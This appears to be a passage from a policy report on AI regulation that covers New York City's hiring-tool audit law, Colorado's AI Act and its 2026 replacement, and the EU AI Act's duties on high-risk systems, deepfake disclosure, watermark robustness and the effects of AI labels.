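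### What an employer has to do

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, which are roughly programs that learn from data to score, rank or classify applicants and that play a large enough part in the employer's decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "large enough", and much of the law's later trouble comes from that definition. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice. But the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that only searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply. The law covers only jobs that are at an office in the city at least part of the time, or remote jobs attached to a city office.

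An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the software company or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.
- It must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the numbers and results for each group. The summary has to stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
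- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available, but the employer needn't offer one.

Fines range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023). Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 every day, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. All of these duties fall on the employer. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, who has the training data and the code but no obligations under the law. (The EU AI Act, by contrast, puts duties on both providers and deployers of hiring systems.)

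### Calculating an impact ratio

Suppose 400 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 90 of the women for interview. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the software selects:

- men: 100 ÷ 400 = 25%
- women: 90 ÷ 500 = 18%

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72, and for men it is 1. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

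The employer's ratio of 0.72 falls short of the *four-fifths rule*, a federal rule of thumb. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, which may justify an investigation. Local Law 144 calculates the ratio in the same way but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish its 0.72 and keep using the software. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination, enforced by other agencies, still apply.

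The council was relying on publicity. It expected applicants to avoid employers with poor ratios or ask for another process, employers to worry about lawsuits, and vendors to improve their products to keep customers. This works only if the published ratio is a fair guide to how the software treats people, and it may not be, for several reasons.

Some tools score every applicant without selecting anybody. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But an employer with one vacancy doesn't interview the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

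Missing data can also hide a problem. Many applicants decline to give their sex or race, and the department doesn't let auditors infer it. The summary must give the number of these applicants but needn't include their results. Suppose the software selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 105 of 500 women (21%), for a ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. If another 100 applicants who left the question blank were all women, and the software selected only five of them, the true rate for women would be 110 out of 600 and the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule given the possible effect of missing data.

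Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically reasonable, because a single decision can change a small group's ratio too much for the figure to be very useful. In the department's own example of 2,571 invented applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The software selected 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. But when auditors leave these ratios out, the smallest groups never get one, however many employers they apply to. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

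### 391 employers and 18 reports

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The researchers started from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added some large internship providers and employers already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

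| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

As with the White House commitments, a missing document doesn't prove a breach. An employer with no published report may not use hiring software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has a report it doesn't want people to read. The 18 reports would mean 90 percent compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6 percent if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required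 to.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, a claim that nobody outside could check. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The published reports may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, without giving a reason. This doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but they have a clear motive to do so. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.72 as evidence, and defending a discrimination case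 may cost far more than the city's fine. Because the law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, those with the lowest ratios, which the public would most want to see, have the strongest reason not to publish.

Applicants got little from the notices and reports. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also contain nothing about human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software can't tell whether a recruiter's ratio would be 0.95 or 0.6.

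### How an employer can stay outside the definition

The council's original wording covered software that would "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. That is an open-ended standard, and the department replaced it with something more precise. Under the final rule, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the software's score, ranking or label alone
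- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached

An employer can tell from the rule whether it is covered, but also how to avoid being covered. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, an interview 30 percent and a written test 30 percent needs a yearly audit. If it changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33 percent, it generally doesn't need one, although it uses the same software on the same applicants and will probably hire almost the same people.

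The stated weights may not reflect how much each criterion affects the outcome. Suppose an employer averages the software's score and an interview mark, both out of 100. The software's scores range from 20 to 90, while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75. The software's score can shift an applicant's average by up to 35 points, but the interview usually shifts it by no more than 2.5, so the software effectively chooses who gets the job. On a literal reading, the law still doesn't apply, because the two criteria have equal weight.

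Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that an earlier draft defined the tools more narrowly than the council had intended. Gerchick and colleagues cite research which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. The department widened one part of the definition in the final version but kept the three conditions.

The problem seems to be what the department chose to define precisely, more than precision itself. Whether the law applies depends on how an employer weighs evidence internally, which the employer controls and nobody else can see. Two companies can rent identical software and have different duties. Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their output, so that any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking needs an audit, however the employer claims to use it. This definition would be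 just as precise and much harder to evade. It would also cover employers who barely look at the score, some of whom would reasonably object to paying for an audit.

If an employer avoids the law by actually giving software less say, people make more of the decision, and some supporters of the law would count that as a success. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased those people are, which the law doesn't measure.

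### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the rule from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department had relied on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two about these tools in that period.

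The low number isn't surprising. The department's guidance asks anyone complaining to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. Also, when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

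The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, among other things, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether these were violations. But the department had drawn its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so it checked those that had done the most to comply and left out the hundreds that had published nothing, where evasion would be.

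The Comptroller concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective". Six months earlier, the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had largely explained why in her testimony to the council (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". Technical experts in another city office had advised on drafting the rule, but the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted them when it judged possible violations.

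It is also unclear how much enforcement power the department thought it had. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

### What the city did afterwards

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process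 for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all of the 17. The accepted changes mostly improve how the department handles complaints, so they don't solve the null-compliance problem, in which nobody knows enough to complain.

Since then, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the agency more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine has stressed enforcing the laws the city already has, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency that would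 take complaints and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Conditions for enforcing the law are better than before. So far, though, they consist only of promises and capacity, and a larger staff will still have to apply the same definition of which tools the law covers.

### The case for a narrow rule

Before the law, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring software treated different groups. By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits and put the results into a public dataset. The audits all used much the same measures. A duty to "use hiring software fairly" would not have produced comparable figures, because each employer would have chosen its own measure or none. The law also created paying work for auditors, who have learnt something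 about what such audits need. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, think the law is most likely to do good by making vendors' customers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. They had some evidence of this from employers who claimed to have stopped using the tools in the city.

The defence has some merit, but the data have serious gaps. The audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. An industry report found that over 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications, although much of that software may fall outside the law. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results and made it impossible to see a trend. Both research teams recommend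 a public register with a fixed format, which would solve this cheaply.

The city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors may use artificial test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and the department deliberately set no requirements for that data so that good practice could develop. This may be sensible for a new profession, but it also means that two audits reporting the same ratio may not be equally trustworthy.

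### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado took nearly the opposite approach. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and other necessities. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid *algorithmic discrimination*, regardless of the software's exact weight in the decision. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.72 would have had to do more than publish it, because the attorney general might have asked what the employer had done about the result.

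The Act combined an open-ended standard of reasonable care with a good deal of management-based regulation. It required deployers to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, notify people, and let them correct data and appeal. A company that did all this could generally rely on a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut it.

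Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that summer they only postponed the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice then challenged the Act in federal court as unconstitutional, and the court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement due to start on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

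| | New York City | Colorado, 2024 Act | Colorado, 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Decides alone, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules people | "High-risk" systems in important decisions | Tools that "materially influence" important decisions |
| Testing | Yearly independent audit, with published results | Yearly impact assessment | No yearly assessment |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | None beyond existing law | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
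| What the person gets | Notice beforehand | Notice, correction and appeal | Notice, an explanation of a bad outcome, and human review on request |

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the replacement for the state's AI Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Critics of the 2024 Act complained about uncertainty and cost. Byte Back (2026) lists the Act's broad scope, the burden on Colorado businesses and doubts about how to comply. The two complaints are hard to separate, because a company that doesn't know what reasonable care means will pay lawyers to tell it and may do more than it needs to. The changes legislators made are probably a better guide to which mattered more, and they suggest that cost mattered at least as much as uncertainty. Legislators removed the reasonable-care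 duty, the vaguest part of the Act, but if uncertainty had been the main objection, they could have kept the duty and specified which tests would satisfy it. They also removed the yearly impact assessments, whose cost a company could have estimated reasonably well, and the new law contains phrases as loose as "materially influence".

Politics outside the state also mattered. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new law to a bipartisan committee that legislators formed amid concerns about overregulation and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The federal government was challenging the original Act in court, which weakened its supporters' position, and a more precise version might have met the same opposition.

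Colorado's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether a duty of reasonable care works, because no court interpreted the duty, no company had to defend its conduct under it, and its cost was only estimated. The experience does fit the earlier argument that legal uncertainty is easier to impose on a handful of rich developers than on every employer, landlord and clinic that buys software. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objected that the replacement law removes important safety and testing requirements. From January, a woman whom software rejects for a job in Colorado should be able to find out what data it used and ask a person to reconsider. The new law will not require the employer to assess each year whether the software rejects women more often than men.

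## The EU AI Act: ethical requirements turned into legal duties

Unlike New York City's hiring law, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on the company that develops hiring software as well as on the employer that uses it. It takes the same approach to credit scoring, exam marking and other sensitive uses. Most of the duties on these systems don't apply until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. Many of the Act's requirements started out in voluntary ethical guidelines, and its history shows how officials turned "AI should be transparent" into a duty for one party to give information to another.

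### From seven requirements to a regulation

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements. People should be able to oversee AI systems, which should be robust and safe, protect privacy and manage data well, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody should also be accountable for them.

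The experts divided transparency into three parts. *Traceability* meant keeping records of the data and methods behind a system's decisions. *Explainability* meant that people could demand a suitable explanation when a system significantly affected their lives. *Communication* meant telling people that they were dealing with AI and what it could and couldn't do. These definitions were clearer than those in most ethics documents of the time, but they left open who had to inform whom. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that it had dropped its "red lines", a list of uses that Europe should never permit, and called the result ethics-washing.

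The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. The law firm Bird & Bird says the Act builds explicitly on the 2019 guidelines. The Act made oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency duties for providers of *high-risk systems*, which are those in listed uses or products that carry its heavier requirements. The red lines returned as a list of banned practices, while environmental well-being stayed mostly voluntary.

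Under the 2021 proposal, information about a high-risk system went mainly from the provider to the company using it and to the authorities. The proposal gave job applicants no right to an explanation when such a system rejected them. The European Parliament called for that right in 2023, along with an assessment of each system's effects on fundamental rights, and the negotiators kept narrower versions of both.

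They also made some of the wording more realistic. Under the proposal, the people overseeing a system were expected to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, 2021). Under the final Act, they are expected to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Taken literally, the proposal's wording would have ruled out any large neural network, because nobody fully understands one.

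### One CV-sorting system

Suppose a Californian company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a logistics firm in Lyon uses it to choose which 50 of 1,000 applicants to interview. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

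A provider can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, and software that ranks CVs almost certainly profiles them. The firm in Lyon therefore can't escape its duties by giving the software's score slightly less weight, as a New York employer can.

| Article | Who must act | What they must provide | Who receives it |
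|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Automatic logs | The employer and provider, and authorities on request |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions for use | The employer |
| 14 | Provider, with the employer | Means to understand, override and stop the software | The recruiter who oversees it |
| 26 | Employer | Notice that it uses the software | Applicants |
| 27 | Some employers only | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | A public authority |
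| 86 | Employer | Explanation of a decision, on request | The applicant |

Article 12 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*) requires that the software be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the Act specifies what the logs must contain, including who verified each match. For CV software, it requires only events "relevant" to a few broad purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, because these arise from how people and software work together. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved all 50 names, but not whether she knew she was allowed to change them.

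The instructions for use are the longest disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover, among other things, the software's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, necessary maintenance and how people should oversee it. The provider can choose how to measure accuracy, but must state the measure and the result. It must also describe how well the software works for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

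That choice matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test applicants were suitable, and the software picked 100 people, of whom 70 were suitable. It classified 940 applicants correctly (those 70, plus the 870 unsuitable people it turned down), so the provider could truthfully state an accuracy of 94 percent, although a program that rejected everybody would be 90 percent accurate. The employer might care more that the software missed 30 of the 100 suitable people.

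Article 14 requires the software to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* sets out. The recruiter must be able to interpret the ranking, override it and stop the software, and must stay aware that people tend to trust automated results too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the employer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. But nobody has to show that the oversight catches mistakes. Ben Green, who studies public policy, concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies expect of them. The same is probably true of a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 1,000 CVs.

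Article 26 also imposes a firmer duty if the employer has reason to think the software presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The employer must then tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the software. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the software on them, although the Act sets no minimum notice period like New York's ten business days.

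A public hospital in Lyon that uses the same software must assess its effects on fundamental rights, but the logistics firm doesn't have to. *Article 27* of the Act limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare and housing among these public services. Most people who apply to private employers therefore aren't covered by this duty.

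Before first using the software, the hospital would have to describe:

- how it will use the software, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee the software, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The hospital then sends the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 is management-based regulation because it doesn't set a level of risk at which the hospital must abandon the software. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is only a minimum and that member states can require stricter scrutiny of public bodies.

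Finally, a rejected applicant can require the employer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even if a recruiter made the final choice. But the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes decisions "based mainly upon" the software's output, so an employer could still argue that the ranking was a minor factor.

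"Clear and meaningful" is as open-ended as the GDPR's wording was. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' federation, wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively, which is close to what the EU's top court decided about the GDPR. A manual commissioned by the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gives businesses guidance on answering requests. The employer may also struggle to explain a ranking that another company's software produced. Article 13 should help, because the provider's instructions must cover any features of the software that help explain its output.

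### Technical standards and the presumption of compliance

Articles 12 to 14 use words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "sufficiently transparent", which EU legislators expected technical standards to make precise. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. A committee with members from companies, universities and other organisations writes each draft, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a *harmonised standard*, and a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers.

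The provider of the CV software could therefore build it to the standard, check its own work, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the software before it goes on sale. The authorities can still investigate later, and the presumption of conformity no longer holds if they find a breach.

The Act therefore combines open-ended duties, written by legislators, with a standard much closer to rules, which a committee is supposed to write. Providers can ignore the standard and show compliance another way, which leaves room for better methods. Most will probably follow it, because proving compliance from scratch is expensive and risky. A standard could, for instance, require providers to report the share of suitable applicants that CV software misses, separately for men and women. Employers would learn more from those figures than from an overall accuracy of 94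 percent.

If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself, and following these creates the same presumption.

### Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

The CE mark comes from laws on physical products, and several scholars doubt that this model suits the protection of rights. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, in *The EU AI Act* (2025), describe the Act as caught between product safety and fundamental rights. Product-safety law assumes that a manufacturer can test a product before selling it and reduce the danger to an acceptable level. This works well for lead in toys, because a given amount of lead is about as harmful in one country as in another.

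Discrimination is different because, under EU law, a test that screens out more women than men can be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it. A demanding fitness test may be justified for firefighters but not for accountants. The Californian provider can't know in advance which jobs its customers will use the software for. A standard requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men would allow a ratio of 0.81 for accountants, even if the employer had no good reason for the gap, and reject 0.79 for firefighters, even if the gap was lawful. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European judges' attention to context is hard to reduce to a fixed measure.

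A related objection is about who decides. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Campaign groups can take part, but they can rarely afford to send someone to years of technical meetings. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the AI committee worked for companies or consultancies.

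People affected by a standard may also have trouble getting access to it, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, the CJEU held that an overriding public interest existed in disclosing harmonised standards. Charging the public to read a transparency standard would fit poorly with the 2019 guidelines.

Defenders of the Act have good replies to parts of this criticism. The presumption covers only the Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, and a CE mark doesn't justify an unlawful decision. Product-safety law also applies before anyone is hurt, so protection doesn't depend on a victim spending years in court, as OQ and CK did.

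In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed standards that make providers disclose the information and trade-offs that matter for fairness, but leave others to decide what is acceptable. In the hiring example, the standard would require the provider to calculate the ratio and give it to the employer, who would have to justify it for the job in question. This seems the most promising answer, because engineers are qualified to specify how to measure a gap but have no special authority to decide how large a gap is fair. Courts would also find it easier to apply discrimination law. But the approach depends on employers examining the ratio or someone challenging them over it, and private employers don't have to do the assessment that would prompt them to examine it.

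In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Maarten Herbosch criticises both the Act and a proposed American moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that neither sweeping ethical requirements nor inaction deals with AI that people can't explain or predict. He would rely on existing law and add narrow duties to keep good documentation and make clear who is accountable. Articles 12 and 13 would fit this approach quite well, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the rest of the Act is worth the burden it imposes.

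### Chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes

Article 50 is easier to understand and has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers AI that can mislead people about what they are seeing or whom they are talking to, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission summarises the duties, which have some exceptions:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
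- Providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated sound, images, video and text so that a computer can detect it.
- Deployers must disclose *deepfakes*, realistic AI-made content that people could mistake for the real thing. For obvious art or satire, a discreet disclosure is enough.
- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
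- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by their physical features.

The provider of an AI system adds a *mark* that machines can read, and the deployer adds a *label* that people can see. If a newspaper publishes a convincing AI-generated photograph of a minister, the image generator's provider has to embed a hidden mark in the image, and the newspaper has to add a visible label. If a chatbot drafts the accompanying article and an editor checks it, the newspaper doesn't have to label the text. This exception is sensible when the editor is careful, but "review" could also mean a quick glance, and readers can't tell which took place.

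The Commission has adopted guidelines to help authorities and companies apply these duties consistently. They explain terms such as "matters of public interest", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and cover the requirement to inform people clearly, no later than their first contact with the AI or the content.

A voluntary code of practice covers the technical methods. In its first draft, from December 2025, independent experts proposed combining *metadata* (information stored in the file, such as which program made it) with a *watermark* hidden in the content, because no single method was reliable enough. Providers would also offer a free detector, and deployers would use a common European icon.

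The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Signing it creates no presumption of compliance (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The duties themselves, however, are binding. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

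The AI Act may already be having an effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models. This goes beyond the company's White House commitments of 2023, which covered marking only for sound and images. The timing suggests that the Act was the reason, although the announcement doesn't show how well the marks work.

### Do marks survive editing?

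Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without the information stored in the file. Online platforms can also remove or ignore it. In October 2025 Washington Post journalists tested eight platforms by uploading an AI-generated video whose metadata identified its origin, and only one platform gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real.

A watermark in text lasts longer because it is a pattern in the words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described an influential version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, a program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the model favour green words. A reader doesn't notice, but a detector that knows how to recreate the lists can count the green words. (Models actually work with *tokens*, which are words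 or parts of words.)

If *T* is the number of words, *G* the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector calculates

- *z* = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is how many more green words there are than chance would produce, and the bottom is how much that number normally varies. Say half the vocabulary is green and the detector reports AI text when *z* is above 4. Suppose a watermarked text contains 70 percent green words, and someone then rewrites it so that only 60 percent are green:

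| Text | Words | Green words | *z* | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| After rewriting | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | No |
| Longer text, rewritten to the same extent | 800 | 480 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Short post, not rewritten | 20 | 14 | 1.8 | No |

A watermark can therefore survive editing if the text is long enough. In a follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same group had people heavily paraphrase watermarked text. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. This makes watermarking much more promising for essays and reports than for social media posts, which may be too short for the watermark to be detected even if nobody edits them.

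Image watermarks can survive ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, but a determined person can often remove them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks made by one method, and the pictures still looked much the same. They found that marks that change an image's content more noticeably could be harder to remove.

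A fraudster can remove the marks from AI-generated content, or use a model whose owner never added any, so marks will mostly catch people who aren't trying to hide anything or don't know how. Article 50 seems to allow for this, since it requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Marking text doesn't have to make it worse. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Google DeepMind tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

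Even a mark that survives may not inform anyone. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a provider can comply fully while someone who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Either the platform has to read the mark and display a notice, or the recipient has to suspect something and find the right detector.

### What labels do to people's beliefs

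Experiments show that AI labels have some effect on people, though not always a helpful one. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

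Labels seem less effective against persuasive arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, some saw one saying a human expert did, and some saw no label. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages changed support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

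This isn't necessarily a failure, because a good argument for paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it. Deepfakes are more worrying, because a video works as evidence that something happened. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who read and believed a warning that the video was fake still let the video affect their judgment of the person's guilt.

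Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false news stories made people more likely to believe false stories that had no warning. AI labels could have a similar effect, particularly if honest publishers use them and dishonest ones don't. These were all short online experiments, and people may get used to labels or learn to ignore them once they see dozens a day. Still, the experiments suggest that disclosure is more reliable at its narrower aim of telling people where content came from than at protecting them from believing something false.

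### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

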